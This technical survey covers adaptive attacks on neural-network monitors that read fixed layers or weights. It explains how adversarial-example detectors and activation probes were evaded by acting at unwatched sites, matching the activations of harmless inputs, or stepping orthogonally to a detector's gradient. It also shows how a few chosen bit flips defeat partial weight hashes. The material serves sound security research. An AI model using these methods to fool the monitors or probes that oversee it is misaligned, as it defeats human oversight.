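# Adaptive attacks on neural-network monitors that watch fixed layers or weights

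## Layers, weights and the monitors placed on them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers sometimes attach a monitor, a much smaller program that reads some of the numbers inside the network and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. Some monitors detect inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead the network, and others detect tampering with the network itself. Many read the same few places every time, which reduces the computation they need. But an attacker who learns which places they read can do harm elsewhere in the network or make the monitored places look ordinary.

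How well this works depends heavily on what the monitor reads. A checksum over one block of weights can't detect changes to any other block, but a change in an early layer's activations usually spreads to later layers, where an attacker has to work to hide it.

### A classifier with eight weights

Take a network that sorts objects into class A or class B from two measurements, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes two numbers:

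h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)

Its second layer turns those into a score for each class:

score A = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂

score B = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂

The class with the higher score is the network's answer. A layer is one such step of computation. The eight fixed multipliers (2, −1, −1 and 2 in the first layer, 1, 0, 0 and 1 in the second) are the weights. Training sets them, and the network then stores them in memory and uses them for every input. The numbers h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network recomputes for each input. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of weights, but the distinction between weights and activations is the same.

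Suppose an object of class A has measurements 1.0 and 0.8. The activations are 1.2 and 0.6, and A's score is 0.6 higher than its strongest rival's. This lead of the correct class over its strongest rival is the decision margin. An attacker who wants a wrong answer has to push the margin below zero.

### What an attacker can change

The input is the easiest part of the system for an attacker to reach. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural one, by some measure of distance, but that the network misclassifies. In the small classifier, changing the measurements to 0.88 and 0.92 lowers the margin to −0.12 and flips the answer to B. For real networks, attackers usually find such inputs by following the gradient of a loss function, whose value grows as the network's answer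 gets worse. They compute which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, make that change, and move the result back toward the original if it is too far away. They repeat these steps, perhaps a thousand times.

An attacker may instead alter a model's stored weights while it runs. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker uses memory faults such as Rowhammer to flip individual bits in those weights. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes an attack in which a single flipped bit in a graphics processor's memory cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%. In the example above, if a fault changed the weight that links h₂ to score B from 1 to 3, B would beat A by 0.6. The altered weight would be used for every later input until someone restored it.

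Weights can also change during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a new task. An attacker who controls some of the training data, or the training itself, can install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by what they control, including the test data, the model's parameters and the training data. In its scheme, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker must plant the behaviour during training and supply the trigger later.

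### What a monitor consists of

A site is any place a monitor can read, such as one layer's activations, one group of weights, or one region of memory. A monitor consists of a set of sites S, a statistic T that condenses the readings from S into one number, and a threshold τ. It raises an alarm when T exceeds τ. Its coverage is the fraction of all sites that are in S. A fixed-location monitor uses the same S for every input and every check.

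*Outside the Box* (2019) presents a monitor for classifiers that reads the output of predefined "watched layers". The designer runs the network on training data and records, for each class, what the watched layer produces for correctly classified examples. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) lists several statistics that designers have computed from one or more layers, including the distance to the centre of the nearest class and a comparison with the smallest box that holds all the training examples. For stored weights, the statistic can be a hash, a short digest that changes when the data change. The monitor raises an alarm if the hash differs from the one the operator recorded earlier.

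Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering τ raises both, so neither means much alone. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, complains that most published evaluations leave out the false-positive rate, and gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, which nobody could use. A recent activation monitor does much better: *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gives 93.1% of harmful chunks detected against 5.44% of benign traces flagged. (The two figures count different things, since a trace is a whole session and a chunk is a piece of one.)

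The small classifier now has two monitors. One adds both activations and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 2.5. The other hashes the four second-layer weights.

| Change | h₁, h₂ | Margin of A | h₁ + h₂ | Activation monitor | Second-layer hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | silent | silent |
| Input becomes (0.88, 0.92) | 0.84, 0.96 | −0.12 | 1.8 | silent | silent |
| First-layer weight from x₂ to h₂ goes from 2 to 3 | 1.2, 1.4 | −0.2 | 2.6 | alarm | silent |
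| Second-layer weight from h₂ to score B goes from 1 to 3 | 1.2, 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.8 | silent | alarm |

All three changes produce the wrong answer. Each monitor catches one of them, and the altered input gets past both.

### Why designers read so few sites

The obvious remedy is to monitor the full output of every layer, but that involves a lot of data. At each layer, a language model produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). With 1,000 tokens and 8,000 numbers per token, one layer produces 8 million numbers and 80 layers produce 640 million. A monitor that uses them all has to store or process them while the user waits.

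Monitoring one layer takes far less compute than monitoring many. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), small classifiers that take activations as their input, read a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model. The model has already computed those activations to answer the user, so obtaining them takes no extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this saving as central to proposals for low-compute misuse detectors, because the alternative is to run a second language model over the full text. Checking more weights also takes more work, because a weight monitor must fetch each one from memory.

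Designers also restrict S because they believe that a few sites matter most. They may give each site a sensitivity score, which estimates how much a change there would harm the output, and monitor the highest-scoring sites. The harm that a single flipped bit can do gives this belief some support. But the ranking depends on the inputs and kinds of change used to produce it, and the most vulnerable site can differ from one input to the next. For activation monitors, the choice of layer sometimes has no stated basis. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the methods it covers are largely generic, with no detail on which layer is appropriate to monitor.

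### The blind spot

Write R for everything that the monitor reads at its sites S. Its two rates are then

true-positive rate = P(T(R) > τ | attack)

false-positive rate = P(T(R) > τ | no attack)

If an attack leaves the distribution of R unchanged, these two probabilities are equal for every statistic T and every threshold τ, so a more sophisticated analysis of the same readings will not help. The monitor does exactly as well as raising alarms at random with the same frequency.

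An approximate match also limits detection. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of R, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. "T(R) exceeds τ" is such an event, so the detection rate and the false-positive rate can differ by at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor catches at most 6% of attacks.

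Chu's "non-transferability theorem" covers the case where a monitor's readings have exactly the same distribution with and without an attack. Chu states it for AI agents, which are language-model systems that keep memories, call software tools and exchange messages. The layers in the theorem are parts of such a system, such as its memory or tool calls, but the argument also applies to sites inside a network. A defence is "pure" if its alarm depends only on readings from one layer. An attack is "localised" at a layer if it leaves the distribution of readings at all other layers unchanged. A pure defence therefore has zero detection power against an attack localised at a different layer.

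This follows almost directly from the definitions. The alarm is a function of the readings, and the readings have the same distribution with and without the attack, so the alarm does too. In any real case, one still has to show that the attack is localised. In the main text, Chu infers from the separateness of two layers that a payload in one produces no change in the other. This is doubtful for an agent, since a malicious tool result can alter the reasoning that comes after it. The formal version in the appendix avoids the problem by making unchanged readings part of the definition. It also sets aside defences that read several layers, attacks that span layers, and indirect effects of one layer on another. Within those limits, the result means in practice that even a large collection of monitors does not help detect a localised attack unless one of them reads the layer where the attack takes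 place.

### When the attacker gets the blind spot for free

The theorem's premise holds exactly for hashes of weights. The second-layer hash in the table is computed from four numbers, and changing a first-layer weight alters none of them, so the digest stays identical. The attacker doesn't have to do anything to hide the change and needs to know only which weights the hash covers, not how the hash function works.

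Activations behave differently because each layer computes its numbers from the ones before. When the first-layer weight goes from 2 to 3, h₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.4 and the sum sets off the alarm, although the activation monitor reads no weights at all. A monitor of this kind can therefore pick up changes at sites outside S, provided that they lie upstream. Downstream changes are another matter. The altered second-layer weight does its damage after the monitor has taken its reading, and the blindness is again exact. (A language model that generates text is a partial exception. It takes each new token back in as input, so once a late change has altered a token, the early layers also receive something different.)

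In a network whose layers form a plain chain, the input affects the output only through the activations of each layer in turn. An attacker who alters the input must therefore change some activations in every layer to change the output, so a monitor on any layer has a change to detect. The attacker has to choose a change that the monitor's statistic misses. This is easy in the small classifier. As long as both activations are positive, h₁ + h₂ equals x₁ + x₂, so adding 0.12 to one measurement and subtracting 0.12 from the other shifts each activation by 0.36 but leaves their sum at 1.8.

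On real networks, the attacker can use an optimiser to find a change that the monitor misses. Tramèr and colleagues found one form of this attack effective against many detectors of adversarial examples. The attacker picks a natural input from another class, then searches for an altered version of the original input whose activations at some inner layer match those of the natural input. The monitor's readings then resemble those for a harmless input, though not the one the attacker started with. Because the attack depends on optimisation, it may fail or require a larger change to the input than the attacker can make.

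### Acting elsewhere and looking normal

An attacker who knows S can adapt by acting at unwatched sites or by making the watched sites look normal. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) described both strategies against programs that detect break-ins from the requests an application makes to its operating system. The attacker can cause harm without making any request, or make only sequences of requests that the detector accepts as normal. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests both strategies in fine-tuned models, with some attackers leaving the scanned layers untouched and others adjusting the scanned weights to pass inspection.

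Monitoring more sites helps against an attacker who acts outside the monitored ones, and monitoring every site rules out that attack. It may do little against an attacker who can make readings look normal, since the extra sites may only add terms to the attacker's optimisation. When the correct weights are known, a sound cryptographic hash all but rules out imitation, because nobody has a practical way to change the weights without changing the hash. Most monitors have no such reference, because no correct values exist for the activations on a new input or for weights that fine-tuning was meant to change. These monitors rely on an estimate of what is typical, so an attacker can aim to produce typical readings.

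### Why tests assume an informed attacker

All of this assumes that the attacker knows which layers or weights the monitor reads. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) includes this assumption in its definition of an adaptive attack. The attacker constructs the attack after the designers have fully specified the defence, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what the attacker can know and do. If the designers then revise the defence, the attack must account for the revision. Adaptive attacks are usually studied with a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights and the monitor's design.

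Real attackers often know less than white-box tests assume. NIST calls white-box assumptions very strong and describes black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries, as the most practical. Two reasons to assume white-box access anyway are that it tests the worst case and that designs rarely stay secret. Wagner and Soto argued that the code of any widely deployed detector will leak, and that an attacker can approximate its record of normal behaviour by studying similar machines. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise assumes that attackers of Google's language model know the deployed defence and will probably optimise against it, so tests with fixed attacks can overstate security. Secret keys and fresh random choices differ from designs because the defender can replace them after a leak.

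A monitor that withstands one adaptive attack may still be vulnerable to another. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although the designers had already tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and each attack had to be tuned to its target.

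## Detectors that read hidden layers, and inputs altered to pass them

In 2017 and 2018, several research groups built detectors that look for adversarial inputs in the hidden layers of an image classifier, the layers between its input and output. They expected that a change too small for a person to notice would still detectably change the activations. Their early tests supported this, and some detectors separated altered images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But in most of those tests the attacker did not know about the detector, and attackers who did usually evaded it.

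The tests mostly used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and its images are usually harder to detect.

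### How the detectors chose their layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a small second network to read one layer of a classifier and estimate the probability that the input is adversarial. They froze a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, made an altered copy of each training image, and trained the detector to tell originals from copies. They compared several depths and found that the best layer to read depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best against the fast gradient sign method and its iterative versions. A later layer worked best against DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward the nearest class boundary, so they moved the detector there for those tests. Detection accuracy was above 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

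The last hidden layer was the choice of Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They reasoned that deeper layers arrange each class in a simpler shape, which makes unusual points easier to find. For an image x that the network assigns to class t, their density score is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where φ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. A low score means that few training images of that class produce similar activations. Together with a measure of the network's uncertainty, the score gave an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST. (AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so guessing gives 50%.) Feinman and colleagues also pointed out a gap.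 The density score may miss an altered image that lands very near the natural images of the wrong class, which is where an informed attacker would aim.

Two later detectors read many layers and left it to a statistical fit to decide how much each one counts. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a given point. If the neighbours of a point lie along a line, doubling the search radius doubles their number, and if they fill a plane, it quadruples it. From the distances r₁ to r_k between an image's activations and those of its k nearest neighbours in a batch of normal images, the estimate is

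LID = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images. An attack can change an image in any direction, so an altered image should lie just outside that region and have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Ma and colleagues estimated LID at every layer and combined the results with logistic regression, which learns one weight per layer. On CIFAR-10, only the final, densely connected layers did better than chance, and the output layer did best. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 97.6% to 99.2% on three datasets.

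Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is a layer's activations, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the activations of natural images vary little. Lee and colleagues computed this distance at the end of each block of layers and added the results with weights fitted to examples of attacks. Layers that did not help received a weight near zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, the detector reached an AUROC of 95.8% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 82.2% for LID. When they fitted the weights only to fast-gradient-sign images, the AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner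 attack was still 93.9%, but against DeepFool it fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes a separate detector on every intermediate layer, though the detectors' locations are still fixed. Their average detection accuracy across four standard attacks was 92.7% on one dataset and 90.5% on another.

### The attack as constrained optimisation

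An attacker who knows the detector wants a wrong answer and no alarm. Write C(x) for the class the network chooses, T(x) for the detector's score, τ for its threshold and t for the wrong class the attacker wants. The problem is then to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) = t and T(x′) ≤ τ

Gradient methods cannot handle the condition C(x′) = t directly, because the chosen class jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. Attackers replace it with a penalty that falls smoothly. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

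‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)_t, −κ)

where Z holds the network's raw class scores. The penalty ℓ falls as class t overtakes its rivals and stops falling once t leads by κ, the confidence setting. The constant c balances a small change against a convincing mistake, and the attacker finds it by trial.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, brought the detector into this scheme by treating "adversarial" as one more class. If the network has N classes and the detector's raw output Z_D(x) is positive when it raises an alarm, they gave the extra class the score

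(Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z(x)ⱼ

When the largest class score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm. So an ordinary attack on this enlarged classifier that ends in class t both fools the original classifier and passes the detector. The formula also keeps the new score on the same scale as the old ones. Otherwise, no single value of c would work well.

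In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One did not know that a detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew its design and training method but did not have the trained detector. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. None withstood the attacker with full knowledge. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

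A copy of the Metzen detector caught 99% of simple attacks. When the attacker used the Carlini-Wagner attack without knowing about the detector, the best trained version caught 81% of the altered images but also flagged 28% of natural ones. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector evaded it completely, though the average distance between the original and altered images rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. Keeping the trained detector secret helped little. When the attacker trained a substitute on a separate half of the data, 84% of the images that passed the substitute also passed the real detector. More confident attacks raised this to 98% but increased the distance by another 28%.

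Metzen and colleagues had already found that their detector could be fooled. When they combined the detector's gradient with the classifier's in an iterative attack, detection fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. They then trained a new detector on such attacks, generated against it as it learned, and detection stayed above 70% for every mixture of the two gradients. Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy of the detector on a fixed set of altered images, so their result does not establish how well the hardened detector resists attack. But the 70% figure was measured against an attack that could change each pixel by only 1 part in 255, and detection at that rate would still miss many attacks.

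The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that weren't adapted to it, since 80% of altered images scored as more typical than the originals. It did better on MNIST, where an attacker who knew about the detector had to change images by an average distance of 3.81, up from 2.05. The adapted attack first found an ordinary adversarial image and then adjusted it until the density score looked normal. The attack estimated that score from only 100 training images, so the attacker doesn't need all of the defender's data.

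Another of the ten detectors, a cascade by Li and Li, failed even though it read several layers. It checked convolutional layers one after another and accepted an image only if every stage accepted it. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first stage caught 56% of altered CIFAR-10 images and flagged 40% of natural ones. Because a false alarm at any stage was enough to reject an image, the whole cascade flagged 98% of natural images.

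### Copying the activations of a harmless image

The attacker can also avoid modelling the detector at all, by matching the inner activations of a natural input from another class. Sabour and colleagues published this attack, known as feature matching, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). For a source image x, a natural guide image x_g and a layer k, the attacker's problem is to

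minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x_g)‖² subject to no pixel changing by more than ε

An attack that copies the activations of a natural image is close to ideal against a detector that measures how far activations lie from those of natural images.

Because the network processes its input layer by layer, an exact match at layer k would produce exact matches at every later layer. An attacker facing a detector that reads layers 5, 10 and 15 can therefore target layer 5 alone. In practice the match is approximate, and later layers may amplify any remaining difference.

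Earlier layers should be harder to match, since an exact match at the input would mean turning the source image into the guide image. This is a reason to monitor early layers, but Ma and colleagues found that LID barely separated attacks from normal images there.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including a detector by Roth and colleagues that adds random noise to an image and measures how the class scores shift. The attackers altered images so that their scores matched those of a natural image from another class. Under noise, the scores of the altered images then also shifted as a natural image's would.

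A detector that compresses its readings is easier to evade. To save computation, Lee and colleagues reduce each feature map, the grid of numbers that one filter produces across the image, to its average. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) argues that this makes the detector breakable even though it reads several layers. The paper considers unfamiliar inputs passed off as familiar ones, but averaging discards the same information in misclassification attacks. It reduces a 32-by-32 map from 1,024 numbers to one, and an attacker can change those numbers undetected as long as their average stays the same.

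### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Ma and colleagues tested LID against an informed attacker. They added an LID term to the Carlini-Wagner penalty and attacked 1,000 images per dataset. The attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images when the detector read one layer, and the detector caught every attack when it read all layers. They concluded that including LID in the attack did not make detection harder.

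*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports better results from a much cruder attack, which ignored the detector and only raised the confidence setting κ. On CIFAR-10, detection fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 43% at κ = 20, even though the detector had been trained on attacks of the same kind and confidence. *Obfuscated Gradients*, published the same year, also reports defeating LID. The earlier attack therefore failed more because of its penalty term than because the detector was strong. Carlini and Wagner had warned that the obvious penalty often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. For example, a randomised detector caught 60% of attacks that used their usual formula, but a better formula fooled it 98% of the time.

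Informed attacks often fail because their two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, compete. An attack that minimizes the sum of both penalties may keep pushing an image further toward the wrong class long after the classifier has been fooled, and raise the detector's score in the process. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues proposed orthogonal projected gradient descent, which works on only one goal at each step. It pushes toward misclassification if the network still gives the right answer, and otherwise lowers the detector's score. It also removes the component of each step that lies along the other goal's gradient, so progress on one goal does not, to a first approximation, undo the other. They tested the method on four detectors, including one that reads a classifier's dense layers, and reported that it reduced classification accuracy to 0% with a detection rate of 0%.

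### What it costs to leave the readings alone

The same projection can be used to estimate how much a monitor should hinder an attacker. Let g and u be the gradients of the loss and the monitor's score with respect to the input. A small change δ to the input raises the loss by about g·δ and the score by about u·δ. With no monitor, the attacker's best change of length ε points along g and raises the loss by about ε‖g‖.

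Now suppose the score must not move, so that u·δ = 0. The best direction is whatever is left of g once the attacker removes its component along u:

g⊥ = g − (g·û)û, where û = u/‖u‖

‖g⊥‖ = ‖g‖ sin θ

where θ is the angle between g and u. The attacker keeps a fraction sin θ of the effect and needs a change 1/sin θ times as long to make up for the loss.

| Angle between g and u | Effect kept | Length needed for the full effect |
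|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 1.00 times |
| 60° | 87% | 1.15 times |
| 30° | 50% | 2.00 times |
| 10° | 17% | 5.76 times |

In the small classifier with two measurements and eight weights, the difficulty of evading a monitor depends on what it reads. While both activations are positive, A's margin is 3(x₁ − x₂) and the monitored sum h₁ + h₂ is x₁ + x₂. Their gradients, (3, −3) and (1, 1), are at right angles, so the shortest change that brings the margin to zero leaves the sum unchanged. A monitor that reads h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ alone is harder to evade, because the gradient of h₁ is only 18° from that of the margin. Starting from (1.0, 0.8), the shortest change that brings the margin to zero has length 0.14. To do so while keeping h₁ at 1.2, the attacker has to move to (1.2, 1.2), a distance of 0.45, which is more than three times as far. If a monitor checked h₁ and h₂ separately for any change,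 it would detect every change to the input.

Real inputs have many more dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose the monitor watches k random directions in a space of d dimensions. On average, g spreads its squared length evenly over all d, so the unwatched directions hold a share (d − k)/d of it, and the attacker keeps a fraction

√(1 − k/d)

of the effect. With d = 3,072 and k = 100, that is 98%. To make the attacker double the size of the change, the monitor would have to watch three-quarters of all directions, or 2,304.

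The estimate is pessimistic for the attacker in one respect, since a real threshold leaves some room. If the change may extend a distance b along û before the alarm goes off, the attacker can use that room and gains

‖g‖ (b cos θ + √(ε² − b²) sin θ)

as long as b is smaller than ε cos θ. At an angle of 30° and with b equal to half of ε, the attacker keeps 87% of the effect instead of 50%. And if the alarm only reacts to a high score, an attack that happens to lower the score meets no obstacle.

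Carlini and Wagner got altered images past a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel without changing any of the directions it checked. The detector used principal component analysis, which describes images in terms of directions, called components, ordered from most to least by how much natural images vary along them. It looked for unusual activity in the last components, where natural digits hardly vary, so Carlini and Wagner confined their changes to the first components.

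### Where the estimate breaks down

Because designers don't choose directions at random, the attacker can lose more or less than the formula for random directions predicts. A monitor on the sites that matter most to the output is likely to read directions close to g, and the loss to the attacker can then be large even when k is small. The loss can also be smaller than predicted. Bhagoji and colleagues trained digit classifiers that use only the first 25 of 784 principal components, which leaves the attacker 25 useful directions. If these directions were random, the formula would predict that the required change grows by a factor of 5.6. Carlini and Wagner measured a factor of just under three, relative to the version that keeps all 784 components. The comparison is rough because each version is a separately trained network, but the smaller increase makes sense, since the first components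 carry much of the information a digit classifier needs.

Neuron-level Inverse Perturbation, a defence by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations*, tests what happens when a defence concentrates on influential neurons. For each neuron n in one layer, it computes an influence

σₙ = (∂y_c / ∂φₙ) · φₙ

the neuron's output φₙ multiplied by how strongly the confidence y_c in the predicted class responds to it. Chen and colleagues observed that attacks tend to suppress the neurons with the highest influence and strengthen those with the lowest. From harmless images the defence prepares a stock of small changes that do the reverse. It then compares a new input's remaining neurons, those in the middle of the ranking, with the stored records to pick a change, adds that change to the input and classifies it again. It repairs inputs and raises no alarm, but it depends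 in the same way on a few selected neurons. The best layer lay between the convolutional and dense parts of the network, and going deeper brought no further gain.

Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence in two ways, with five neurons selected from each end of the ranking. The first attack changed the remaining neurons' influence as much as possible from its values on the original image, while also raising the classifier's loss. It succeeded on 14.4% to 25.6% of images, depending on the dataset and network. The second was designed to keep the whole layer's influence values close to their original pattern, and succeeded on 21.9% to 31.1%. If the ten selected neurons were random directions in a layer of 512, an attacker who avoided them would keep 99% of the effect. The low success rates are consistent with the selected neurons not being random.

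These results are weak evidence of robustness because each attack ran for only 10 rounds, where strong attacks may run for a thousand, and neither included the repair step in its calculation. A stronger attacker would search for an image that the network still gets wrong after the repair. This may be feasible because the defence can work with a small set of repairs. It corrected about 82% of standard attacks when its repairs were prepared from only ten harmless images, so an attacker might need to defeat as few as ten possible repairs.

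Nonlinear detectors depart from the estimate in another way. If a detector reduces the activations it reads to one score, that score has a single gradient at any given input, however many activations it reads. To a first approximation, the attacker loses one direction out of 3,072. A cascade of separate checks removes at most one direction per stage. This holds only for small changes, because the Mahalanobis distance grows with the square of the deviation, and a large change in a direction that looked safe at the start can raise the score sharply. Attackers handle this by recomputing both gradients after every small step. This works well when the score is smooth, but less well when the detector depends on nearest neighbours, because the neighbours change along the way and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient at the next.

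### Detectors in 2026

Researchers still compare new detectors with the older methods. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which studies how to recognise inputs unlike the training data, uses two Mahalanobis detectors for comparison, one that reads the second-to-last layer and one that combines several layers. As in 2018, logistic regression on fast-gradient-sign images sets the weight given to each layer.

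*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) describes a newer detector that reads a hidden layer from outside the chip by measuring the power a microcontroller draws while it runs a small neural network. This works because altered inputs produce unusual activations, and the chip's power use varies with the numbers it processes. To choose a layer, Paul and Zuzak ran a representative attacked image through two networks and compared the power traces layer by layer. The attacked image differed most clearly from normal inputs at the last fully connected layer, so they used that layer from then on. Across 318,400 test inputs on two chips, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

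Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the detection threshold and starts with a large change, then makes it smaller until the alarm stops. In 500 runs for each attack, the alarm never stopped while the network was still wrong. This test is limited because shrinking a change without altering its direction reduces its effects on the loss and on the score roughly in proportion. The attacker never looks for a direction that affects the loss but not the score. Feature matching would be a more demanding test. If an altered image gave the last layer nearly the same numbers as a natural image of the wrong class, the chip would do nearly the same work, and the power trace should look normal. Paul and Zuzak do not report such an attack.

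### Whether a higher price is enough

Defenders can argue that a detector is still useful if it forces the attacker to make larger changes. Carlini and Wagner's measurements partly support this. On MNIST, evading the density detector required changes so large that people could begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, however, altered images remained indistinguishable from the originals despite a 34% increase in the size of the changes for the Metzen detector and a much larger increase for the randomised detector. Visible changes also help the defender only if somebody looks at the images, so they don't help an automatic filter that processes millions of uploads.

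The price matters more if something else limits the size of the change, and a detector would be very valuable if it reliably caught every attack up to that limit. In 2022, Tramèr argued that this is nearly as hard as building a classifier that gets the altered images right in the first place. Suppose a detector and classifier together are robust at distance ε. For a natural image x, this means that the system accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. From such a system one can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, with no rejections:

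1. Given an input x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
2. Output the label that the original classifier gives to the accepted image.

If x′ lies within ε/2 of a natural image x, the search must succeed, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′ and so within ε of x. Since the detector also accepted that image, its label must be correct.

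The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, a detector can reject any input if the classifier assigns different labels to points within ε/2 of it. The detector accepts a natural image because the classifier gives every point within ε/2 of it the same label. If an altered image is within ε of a natural one, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both and gets the correct label, so the detector accepts the altered image only if the classifier labels it correctly too.

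Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within a given distance would take far too long. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist without yielding a fast, robust classifier. But building a classifier from a detector needs no extra training data, which makes the construction a useful check on published claims. Tramèr applied it to more than a dozen detectors and found that, for most of them, the reported results would imply classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built. Either the designers had unknowingly solved a much harder problem, or the attacks they used to test their detectors were too weak. The argument treats the detector as a black box, so it applies equally to detectors that read one layer or all of them.

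## Checksums and hashes on selected weights

When a monitor holds a good hash of the correct weights, an attacker can't hide changes to those weights and has to change ones the monitor doesn't check. Defenders who check only some weights therefore have to guess which ones an attacker would change, and many do this by ranking the weights with a method taken from an attack.

### Why a few flipped bits are enough

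Many networks are quantised. They store each weight as a small whole number, often 8 bits long, and multiply it by a scale factor that the whole layer shares. In two's complement, the usual format for signed numbers, the bits b₇ to b₀ stand for

w = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 1·b₀

Flipping the lowest bit changes w by 1, but flipping the top bit changes it by 128, turning 5 into −123. Most trained weights are close to zero, so flipping one top bit can make a small weight one of the largest in its layer in magnitude, and the error then affects every input.

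Most bit flips do little harm. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan flipped 100 random bits in a quantised ResNet-18 image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) fell by less than 1%. But flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

They found those 13 bits with progressive bit search. The attacker needs the model's weights and a small batch of inputs, and repeats these steps:

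1. Run the batch and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient, flip it, measure the loss, and flip it back.
3. Compare the layers and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.

The gradient is only a rough guide, because a flip is a large change and a gradient describes small ones. Measuring the loss corrects for this, but only for one candidate per layer.

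By the chain rule, a bit's gradient is its weight's gradient multiplied by the bit's place value, so the top bit of any weight has the largest gradient. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,000 flips chosen by the search on each of two networks. The search flipped a top bit all 1,000 times on ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, and 913 times on ResNet-18.

Given this regularity, a defender could save work by running the attacker's ranking and protecting only what ranks highest, but the ranking depends on the batch. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran the search on ResNet-20 with three different batches. Each run concentrated its flips in a few layers, but no layer received a flip in all three.

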